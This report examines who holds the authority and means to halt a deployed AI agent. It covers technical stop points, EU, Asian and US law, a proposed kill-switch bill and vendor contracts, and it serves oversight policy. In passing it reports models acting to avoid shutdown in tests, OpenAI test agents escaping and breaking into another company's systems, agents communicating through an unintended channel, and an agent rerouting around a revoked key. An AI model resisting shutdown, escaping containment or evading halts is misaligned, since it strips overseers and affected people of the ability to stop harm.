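# Who actually holds the authority to halt a deployed AI agent

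## What it means to hold the authority to halt an AI agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools, accounts or machines, with limited human supervision. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, make payments and order goods. Sometimes someone has to stop an agent, perhaps because it has misread its instructions or is relying on false information. Halt authority is the recognised right to stop an agent, and it can come from a law, a contract or a company rule. It is often hard to say who holds this authority because a deployed agent depends on several organisations, each of which controls a different part.

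Suppose a retailer with forty shops uses an agent to buy its stock. Every hour the agent reads the stock records, estimates what the shops will sell and sends orders to suppliers. One Friday evening the stock records break and show zero umbrellas in every shop. The agent orders umbrellas, then orders them again an hour later because the records still show zero.

The agent's decisions come from a large language model. The company that trained the model is the developer, and it runs the model on its own machines for thousands of customers. The retailer is the deployer because it put the agent to work for its own purposes, and the agent acts through the retailer's ordering, email and payment accounts. The operator is a night clerk in the purchasing office who watches the agent's activity log. The agent's program runs on a server that the retailer rents from a cloud firm, which is an infrastructure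 provider. The umbrella maker is an affected party because it neither built nor deployed the agent but is now buying cloth to fill orders that nobody wanted.

Real arrangements often involve more parties. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), places platform, system and tool providers between the developer and the deployer, and allows for one organisation filling several of these roles. Roles can also move between firms. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, replaces the original provider as the system's "provider" in law. The legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that this can shift the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

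### Right, capacity and readiness

"Holding the authority" to halt the purchasing agent could mean having the right to halt it, having the practical means to do so, or being the person who would actually do it when needed. On that Friday evening, different people meet these definitions.

The retailer's policy names the head of purchasing as the person who may suspend the agent. She has the right to stop it but not the capacity, because she is at dinner and has never had a login for the server, which a contractor set up. The cloud firm has the capacity to switch the server off in seconds, but it doesn't know that the umbrellas are a mistake, and its contract gives it no right to decide what a customer buys. The umbrella maker was the first to notice something odd, at the second order, but it has neither the right nor the capacity to halt the agent. It can refuse the orders it receives, but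 that doesn't stop the agent from ordering from other umbrella makers.

The clerk has a stop button and permission to press it. The button stops the whole agent, including its orders for tomorrow's milk and batteries. If the clerk presses it and the umbrella orders turn out to be for a promotion that nobody mentioned, forty shops will have gaps on their shelves and the clerk will have to explain why. So the clerk decides to wait for one more order. The clerk has the authority to stop the agent but lacks the readiness to use it. In Perez's count of AI incidents, a stop was available but unused in about a third of the unstopped cases, and readiness may have been missing there too. Some older industries try to create it through a stop-work authority, a rule that lets any worker stop a job they think is unsafe.

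Perez describes the same mismatch in general terms and adds that a party that profits from the agent's continued operation may have little reason to interrupt it. A developer that charges by the request, for example, earns more when an agent is stuck in a loop. The capacity to halt an agent can also be split even when it runs on a single machine. The clerk may be able to end the program, while a scheduling tool that only the IT department controls restarts it at the start of the next hour. Stopping it for good then requires both the clerk and the IT department.

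The person running an agent may not have a way to stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for four autonomous agents (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the customer could only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The index did not test the products' behaviour, so some may have stop controls that are undocumented, but a deployer is unlikely to find such a control when it is needed.

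### Six places to halt a running agent

A model produces text, including requests such as one to order 500 umbrellas from a certain supplier. A request does nothing until it is carried out by the agent's program, which is ordinary software that holds the retailer's passwords and digital keys. Perez concludes that whatever the model produces, people can stop the program by conventional means, by cancelling a key, closing an account or cutting a connection. A halt cannot rest on the agent's cooperation, because in tests some leading models have acted to avoid being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests, however, that most models' results may count against any widespread tendency to do so.

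Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. The table applies them to the umbrella orders.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | The model writes no new orders | The program may still send orders already written |
| The interfaces to tools and accounts | Retailer | The agent loses the ordering system | The program may retry, or reach suppliers by another route |
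| The program's server | Retailer or cloud firm | The program ends | Someone can start it again elsewhere; the model still serves other customers |
| The model's servers | Developer | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with orders already on their way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The model has nothing to run on | The program, and every order already issued |
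| The power supply | Power company or data centre | The equipment goes dark | Everything outside the building |

The retailer can probably act fastest at the interface, where the clerk, or whoever holds the right login, cancels the key that opens the ordering system. But the agent also has an email account, and a program built to finish its task may respond to a refused connection by emailing the supplier instead. The halt works only if the retailer knows and closes every route the agent could use. Shutting down the server avoids this problem, but anyone who can start the program elsewhere has to know that it should stay off.

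The developer can stop new orders more cleanly by refusing requests from the retailer's account, which works whatever tools the agent has. But it would first have to learn that something was wrong, and a purchasing agent ordering umbrellas looks normal from the developer's side. Shutting down the model's servers would also stop the orders, but it would cut off every other customer who depends on them.

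Controlling processors or cutting power is an even less precise way to halt an agent. Perez observes that government export controls on advanced chips restrict who may acquire them but not what runs on them afterwards. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working are still only a proposal. Cutting the power immediately stops the machines it supplies, but it may destroy or corrupt the logs, leaving the retailer unable to tell which orders went out.

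Perez acknowledges that the list is incomplete. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to keep separate exchanged messages through a shared store of software components. Cutting off that store would have been a seventh kind of halt. It matters more to the retailer that no party in the example can reach all six places, and that a halt at any one of them leaves something running.

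### What carries on, and what nobody can take back

Some of what an agent has started can continue after it is halted, and the retailer may find this hard to see. Suppose the agent has reserved a lorry with a delivery firm and left a message in the firm's queue asking it to confirm. The clerk then cancels the task and gets an acknowledgement, the IT department revokes the agent's key, and the program ends. All three checks pass, but twenty minutes later the delivery firm's software reads the message and turns the reservation into a paid booking.

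The case adapts one from *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), which explains why each check falls short. In the common protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, a cancellation is a request to stop, and an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has ended. Revoking a key voids that key, but keys made from it may remain valid and work that another system has already accepted may continue. The end of one program does not show that other programs have stopped.

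Delegation makes an agent harder to halt. If the purchasing agent has handed the haggling to sub-agents, someone may have to intervene on each of them, a point *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes from the legal scholar Noam Kolt. The paper's own remedy is a "kill switch" written into contracts, under which revoking one permission voids every credential derived from it. This would cut off the sub-agents' access, but it would not by itself deal with the message in the delivery firm's queue.

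A halt can also stop too much. If the retailer's human buyers use the same delivery software, shutting it down to stop the agent's lorry would cancel their bookings too. Zhu and Wang therefore propose cutting off only what depends on the withdrawn permission. Their method places a barrier at each point where an action could take effect and accounts for every message in transit between systems. It then returns one of three answers: stopped, not stopped, or cannot tell. A timeout never counts as stopped. In their trials, an already scheduled action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the permission at its source. Two runs that added the barrier blocked it. The test was small and used software they had built themselves, and the method needs every system involved to cooperate. If a supplier's system gives no usable evidence of what it has accepted,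 the answer is "cannot tell".

No halt at any of the six places recalls a sent message, such as an order that has already arrived, reverses a payment or restores a changed record, even one in the retailer's own database. For this reason IMDA advises organisations to require human approval before an agent makes a payment, sends a communication or permanently deletes data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancellation periods and named arbitrators for high-value commitments, so that the parties can contest or unwind them afterwards, "though only at human speed". That may be too slow for the umbrella order, because the maker has cut the cloth by Monday morning.

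In engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm and people can leave it alone. According to Perez, whether a halted agent has reached a safe state depends on where it stopped and what was preserved at each step. An agent that stops after booking a second lorry but before cancelling the first has not reached a safe state.

### Pauses, withdrawals, recalls and releases

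A halt here means any act that stops a running agent or one of its activities, temporarily or permanently. A pause is a halt that somebody expects to end. A clerk who pauses an agent on Friday leaves its accounts and instructions in place. The right to restart it, called restart authority, need not belong to the clerk. If nobody in particular holds that right, a colleague may restart the agent on Saturday without knowing why it was off. Record-keeping helps, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that organisations class each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that removing its permissions does not also delete the evidence of what it did.

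Withdrawing one capability is narrower than stopping the agent entirely. The retailer could bar the agent from buying umbrellas, or from spending above a limit, and let it keep ordering milk. If the product allows this, it is a much easier decision for a clerk who fears empty shelves.

A market recall, unlike a halt, concerns whether a product may remain available and in use. It usually comes from a manufacturer or a public authority after some inquiry. The two overlap somewhat, because the AI Act's definition of recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use, and such an order would apply to an agent already at work. But a recall would still be a poor way to stop an agent urgently, since an inquiry usually comes first.

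When a developer decides not to release a model, there is no deployed agent to stop. Perez finds that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying or withholding models but not halting one already running. Even a pause in development can be partial. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was then developing, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet tighter security controls, but continued developing the model.

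### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a rule for stopping a dangerous system has to specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts. These are easy to specify for an escalator, which has a stop button that anyone may press in an emergency. The accident is in plain view, and an ordinary passenger knows enough to judge whether to press it.

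For the purchasing agent, answering the first question means returning to the six places and considering the speed and side effects of a halt at each. The second requires a name and a way to contest the decision, in case the umbrellas were ordered for a promotion. It is harder to decide what evidence justifies a halt, because one large order is normal business, and so are two in a wet week. The retailer could set a threshold in advance, such as a third order for the same goods in a day, so that the clerk would not have to rely on nerve alone. A threshold makes the clerk more likely to be ready to act but does not guarantee it. Perez includes among the ways a stop can fail the case where a person has both the means and the duty to act and still does not.

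The last question is about outsiders like the umbrella maker. At ten o'clock its owner emails the retailer to ask whether it wants a fourth delivery. She knows more about the fault than anyone at the retailer. Unless the retailer has decided beforehand that a supplier's doubt is a reason to stop and look, her email waits in the purchasing inbox, which the agent reads on Friday nights.

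## What the law says about who may halt a running AI system

Few laws written for AI would let anyone order the retailer's purchasing agent to stop. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company safety policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. The provider must do this within 96 hours of learning of the change, but the system keeps running for every other licensee.

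Perez counted a provision if it gave someone the power to order an interruption, or the duty to carry one out or make one possible. He included orders to stop breaking the law where a firm might have to switch off its service to obey. He left out measures against a single user, which interrupt nobody else's service, and general enforcement remedies. He also left out laws on older activities that AI has entered, such as driving, and laws that only ban a kind of output.

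The figure of seven out of forty understates how common stop requirements are. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and twelve are international texts, standards or corporate commitments, most of them non-binding. If the chatbot laws count as one and those twelve are excluded, the figure is seven out of sixteen. The survey also leaves out driving laws, which matters more here because a self-driving car is an AI agent. Texas law requires a state department to suspend, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation when the vehicle is unsafe to operate. A government may therefore be able to halt an agent under a law outside the survey. It would have to rely on such laws in the eight countries that Perez lists as having no binding AI statute in July 2026, which include the United Kingdom, Canada and India.

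### Who can stop a system under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's halt provisions apply to "high-risk" systems, which are those used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, credit and education, or as safety components in regulated products. The purchasing agent would almost certainly fall outside these rules, because buying umbrellas is not a listed purpose. Hiring is, so the rules could apply if the same retailer also bought an agent to screen job applications and it started rejecting everyone with a gap in their work history.

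Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, here the software firm that built and sold the screening agent, to give the people overseeing the agent a way to interrupt it. This may be a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider has to describe its oversight measures in the instructions for use. A recital, which explains the Act's aims but is not binding by itself, adds that the system should not be able to override its own built-in constraints. The Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one.

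Under Article 26(2), the retailer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to giving a particular person authority to halt the system. The overseer decides whether and when to use the stop button, and Article 14 doesn't oblige anyone to press it.

Article 26(5) places a duty on the retailer as deployer. If the retailer has reason to consider that using the agent as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the public authority. The retailer makes this judgement, but it monitors the agent against instructions that the provider wrote. Perez points out that the Act gives deployers no independent means of finding risks that remain when they follow those instructions. A recruiter who reads the rejected applications might notice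 the pattern, while one who sees only the shortlist probably would not. If the retailer suspends the agent, every other employer that bought it can keep using it.

The provider can halt the system for all of those employers. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform its distributors and deployers. The provider again judges its own product, and it loses sales if it finds a violation.

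Each member state has a market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. Under Article 79, if the authority finds that a system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act, it must require the firm responsible to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed fifteen working days. It can impose its own ban, withdrawal or recall only if the firm does not act adequately in that time. Fifteen working days is three weeks, in which an agent that acts every hour would act about 500 times. The authority could set a much shorter deadline, but it would still have to evaluate the system first.

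Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require the firm to remove the risk. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing CE marking (the label declaring that a product meets EU rules). If the fault persists, the authority may restrict or recall the system.

None of these articles lets an authority operate the stop function that Article 14 requires. The authority can order a firm to disable a running system, because the Act's definition of recall covers disabling, but someone at the firm or its customer has to carry out the order. Perez also finds that the Act coordinates these parties only through notices. The deployer informs the provider, the provider informs its distributors and deployers, and both have duties to report to the authority, but no one has to confirm that the system has stopped.

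Article 93 gives the European Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, the large models on which most agents run. The Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the Act's most powerful and least precise way to halt an agent, because withdrawing a model would affect every agent that depends on it. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also commit to withdraw or recall a model on their own initiative if its systemic risks are not acceptable, but each signatory decides for itself what is acceptable.

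Some agents come from the same company that trained the underlying model. For most of these, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, makes the European Commission's AI Office the provider's only supervisor. The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, including the power to order a withdrawal or recall. National authorities still supervise independent businesses that deploy these agents, so one faulty agent may involve two regulators. If a national authority suspects that the provider has broken the rules, it can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

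### Which of the EU duties apply now

The same regulation postponed the parts of the Act that deal directly with running systems. As of December 2026, firms' duties are not yet in force, although the powers of public authorities are.

| Provision | Who acts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in stop function (Article 14) | Provider builds it; deployer's overseer uses it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
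| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | Same dates |
| Suspension of use (Article 26) | Deployer | Same dates |
| Orders about systems on the market (Articles 79, 82 and 83) | National authority or AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Requests about general-purpose models (Article 93) | Commission | 2 August 2026 |

Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which tell firms how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, one such standard was published that month and the rest were still in development. Even the powers that already apply may not be usable everywhere, because in practice enforcement can begin only once a member state has set up its market surveillance authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

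The postponement also weakens public authorities' powers, because it delays the rules that define a high-risk system as well as the duties such a system must meet. An authority can already act against practices the Act bans. But it probably cannot yet use Article 82 or 83 against the screening agent, since both articles concern high-risk systems and the rules that would classify the agent as one do not apply until December 2027.

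Some systems may never need a stop function under the Act. The high-risk rules will not cover a system that was already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Later copies of the same type and model get the same exemption. If the software firm first sells its screening agent in November 2027, it could keep selling that version indefinitely without a stop function. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption's effect on agents will depend on what counts as a significant change. Firms often replace the model underneath an agent, and that may be enough to bring the agent under the rules.

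Perez's survey counts laws that legislatures have enacted, including those that do not yet apply. Three of them provide a way to stop a system in operation, but only the Korean and Vietnamese ones can be used to do so today.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown when one is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a developer, provider or user, who must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. The power would therefore cover an agent giving dangerous instructions to hospital staff, but not one ordering umbrellas.

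This provision has an advantage over the European ones, since the agency doesn't have to find that a firm has broken a rule or wait for the firm to judge its own product. Its weakness is that the act doesn't require anyone to build a shutdown mechanism. The science minister can only publish protection measures that include one and recommend that firms adopt them, so an agency could send a valid request to a firm that has no quick way to obey it. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body in charge of it.

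Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. It requires firms to manage risks and to assign human oversight to high-impact systems. The science minister can order a firm to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Of the national laws in the survey, Perez considers Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence the most complete in assigning responsibility for stopping AI systems. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The competent state agency can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the firm to fail first. Deployers and users are often the first to see that something is wrong, but they only have to record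 and report the incident and help deal with it.

The main limit of Vietnam's law is that its halt power generally applies only after a serious incident. A temporary rule gives the state broader power over systems that were already operating when the law took effect on 1 March 2026. The state authority can request that such a system stop if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This power lasts until firms have to comply with the full law, in March 2027 for most systems and September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance.

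China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Measures on "human-like" AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026 and go a little further. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and keep the records. Regulators can order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct its faults.

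Perez places the Chinese rules among those that close a channel to the system without interrupting the system itself, so tasks that an agent has already started may continue. One provision in the 2023 measures also gives a role to bodies other than the provider. If a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the state internet department notifies these bodies so that they can take technical measures against it. It is unusual for a law to direct one authority to enlist others in cutting off an AI service, but this provision is meant to block a foreign website or app, not to halt an agent safely.

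### Why American states get reports but cannot order a halt

No US federal law creates a general power to stop a running AI system. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export controls. An executive order signed that month set up voluntary early access to powerful models, but that part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

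California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define events that might justify a halt. Developers of the most capable models must report critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

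California requires the developer to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's act, whose current version takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report to an office within the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

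Neither law specifies what the recipient of a report should do next. The states can fine a developer for failing to report, but a report does not trigger any power to suspend the model, restrict its use or order the developer to do so. A developer could report that its model had deceived its monitoring system, keep the model running and still comply fully with the reporting duty. The recipient may also lack the expertise to judge the report. A report could still contribute to a halt by alerting someone who has power under another law, but that would depend on luck or on an arrangement made outside these laws.

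California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. Some operators of large computing clusters would have faced a similar requirement. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The decision to stop a running model would have stayed largely with the company, and the bill did not cover the tools and accounts through which an agent acts.

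### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

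The bill would apply to a company that meets three tests. The company must operate a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or something that incorporates such a system. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The retailer would not qualify, because it uses its agent only for its own buying, but the developer of the underlying model might.

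Under a literal reading, the revenue test could exclude a new model, since a model released this year earned nothing last year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

The Secretary would also have to make rules requiring each covered company to maintain four capabilities:

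- stopping the model from producing output
- ending users' access
- suspending an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky
- shutting the technology down

The third would suit the purchasing agent best, because it would spare the developer's other customers. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated approach that starts with measures such as slowing a system down or disabling one capability. The listed measures also include moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

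The Secretary could order a halt, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Under the bill, a system's ability to cause harm would not be enough, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the power more loosely, as one over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

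The definition of a covered incident is still broad. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes incidents that need not involve any harm: a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Perez objects that the bill reacts to completed incidents and not to imminent harm. The bill's wording supports this, but a system caught hiding its actions from a monitor would already count as a covered incident, possibly well before it hurt anyone.

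The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. Its definition of a covered incident excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were under test. Lawyers could argue that, for the bill's purposes, the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. They could also dispute whether a model that no customer could yet use made its developer a covered company.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could include any of the four measures. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating data, and notify operators and users as far as practicable. It would then have to confirm to the Secretary that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The EU act has no equivalent verification step. A company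 that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still depend on the company's cooperation, because the company's staff would carry out the shutdown.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Only the company could make these requests. A hospital that relied on the model would receive a notice, if practicable, but the bill would give it no way to ask for an exception.

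The bill sets no expiry date for an order, no conditions for switching the system back on and no procedure for deciding whether those conditions have been met. Presumably the Secretary could allow a restart by lifting the order, or a court could do so by striking it down. A company that fixed the fault a week after the order would have missed the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration, and the bill gives it no specific way to show that the system is safe again.

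A law can specify who decides whether a halted AI system restarts. California's PAUSE Act, a bill on companion chatbots that did not become law, would have silenced a chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. This restart rule was much easier to write because the bill concerned a single conversation.

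Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The criticism is only partly fair to this bill, which names the official and lists the triggering events but is less clear about what the order would shut off. All four measures act on the covered company's technology, and none is directed at the retailer's ordering system or the cloud server that runs the agent's program. The bill also does not specify the sequence in which a company should apply the measures.

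The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. Perez wrote in early October that it was in a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, with Moran as its only cosponsor. It is not law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

DW reported at the same time on a separate proposal by six lawmakers from both parties that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. An audit might reveal a reason to halt a model, but it would not itself halt the model.

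## What contracts, company policies and product controls say about who can stop an agent

Where no law applies, the right to halt the retailer's purchasing agent depends mostly on contracts. The retailer has one contract with the developer whose model it uses and another with the cloud firm that rents it a server. Suppliers like these usually reserve the right to cut off a customer, but mainly to protect themselves and enforce their own rules, so they have little reason to act if the agent is only buying too many umbrellas.

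### When a supplier may suspend a customer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build on its models. Google Cloud (2025) uses one agreement for both rented servers and AI services, and its change log lists no later amendment to the suspension section (Google Cloud, 2026). The table also includes the business agreement OpenAI used from May 2025. A new version replaced it on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

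| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | A risk to its services or an attack on them; a breach of the law or its usage rules; a legal bar or a material rise in cost; a vendor cutting off Anthropic itself | A legal requirement; a breach of the agreement or policies; a security emergency | A policy breach that the customer fails to correct; a need to protect its services or other customers; a suspected intrusion; a legal requirement; a breach of listed restrictions |
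| Notice | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Reasonable efforts to give notice first, unless there is good reason to skip it | 24 hours to correct a policy breach; none required on the other grounds |
| When access returns | As soon as reasonably possible after the cause is cured | Promptly, once OpenAI verifies that the customer has fixed the problem | When the cause has been resolved |

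All three companies can also suspend a customer that pays late. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026), Google added the right in September 2026 to suspend a customer who pays by a delayed method, such as bank transfer, if it reasonably expects not to be paid. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill, so a supplier might halt it for payment reasons without learning what it was doing.

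The umbrella orders fit none of the other grounds. Buying umbrellas is legal, threatens nobody's servers and probably breaks no usage policy. Anthropic's and Google's lists also don't include harm to outsiders as a separate ground, and such harm would count only if the agent had also broken the law or the company's rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement came a little closer by barring customers from using the service in a way that violates third parties' rights, but the umbrella maker would still struggle to name a right that an unwanted order violates.

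These clauses allow a supplier to suspend a customer but do not require it to. A developer that noticed a customer's agent doing damage could therefore leave it running without breaching the clause. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require some deployers to suspend a risky system.

Read literally, Google's agreement lets the company choose whether to give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy. One section grants the 24 hours, but another lets Google suspend immediately, despite that rule, if the customer breaches any of a list of restrictions. One of those restrictions forbids using the service in violation of the same policy.

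A warning may also go to the wrong person. In 2024 Google told customers that it emails the project owner at the address used to create the project, and that in an emergency a suspension may come without warning. A contractor set up the retailer's server, so the warning might go to the contractor instead of the head of purchasing.

Customers have some say, but mostly after the suspension. Google usually answers an appeal within two business days, so a retailer that appeals on Friday evening might wait until Tuesday. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs and Billing Separately* cites figures from Anthropic's transparency page, which show that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the appeals. The low rate could mean that most bans were correct or that appeals rarely succeed even against mistaken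 bans, and the figures don't show which. The article also mentions Belo, an Argentine startup that lost access for more than 60 accounts after what it called a vague notice.

A customer that wants to contest a suspension under Anthropic's contract must try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days before going to arbitration, although it can ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension. Anthropic therefore risks much less by halting an agent than the retailer's night clerk does, who will have to explain any empty shelves. A supplier can stop an agent without knowing much about what it does, and the customer bears the consequences.

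A vendor or a government can also force Anthropic to stop serving its customers. If a vendor cuts Anthropic off, the contract treats the result as another suspension. The retailer has no contract with that vendor and may not know it exists. The US export-control order of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Perez explains that Anthropic withdrew the two models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

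The supplier's rights are broader where it hosts the whole agent. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, OpenAI can at any time, for any reason and without notice, remove an agent that a business has set up inside ChatGPT. The business that created the agent can do the same. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* give it a similarly broad right to end a school's access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse.

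### What the customer can demand

None of the three suspension clauses gives a customer the right to make the supplier stop a model. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the retailer can end its own contract at any time by giving notice, effective on receipt, but the model continues to serve everyone else. A shop with a broken stock database shouldn't be able to switch off a model that a hospital uses, so this is sensible when the fault lies in the retailer's records, but less so when the customer has found a fault in the model itself. The customer can stop using the model and report the fault, but Anthropic decides whether other customers' agents keep running on it.

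Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if an individual user broke the rules or caused a security emergency, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and could suspend it itself only if the customer failed to act promptly. This made sense because the customer was more likely than OpenAI to know who the user was and what the account was for. If OpenAI suspended the whole customer, it promised only to make reasonable efforts to keep any emergency measure narrow.

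OpenAI's current service terms make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf, for setting limits on it and for reviewing its actions. If an agent makes a mistaken purchase, the user must promptly report the error to the bank or payment provider. OpenAI may well be right that the user knows best what the agent was meant to buy. But the terms depend on someone watching the agent, and the retailer's only oversight on Friday nights is one clerk and an activity log.

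In *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, Goryachev (2026) concludes that a company using someone else's model has shutdown authority only over its own integration. It can cancel the agent's credentials and take it offline, but the developer still controls the model's behaviour. He advises companies to settle, before signing a contract, which shutdown decisions belong to the vendor. A large customer might be able to negotiate this, but a retailer that accepts standard terms online probably can't.

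### Who can order a halt inside a developer

As mentioned earlier, Perez found that the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide only for delaying or withholding a model, not for dealing with one that turns out to be dangerous after release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) helps to explain this gap, because its stated purpose is to track and prepare for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, such as biological and chemical ones. A company can measure a model's capabilities before release, but capability tests won't show whether a particular agent is misbehaving at a given moment.

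Developers do halt running models without such a rule. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for taking a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the model, its servers and everyone using it. Taking a released model offline would cut off service to all its outside customers at once.

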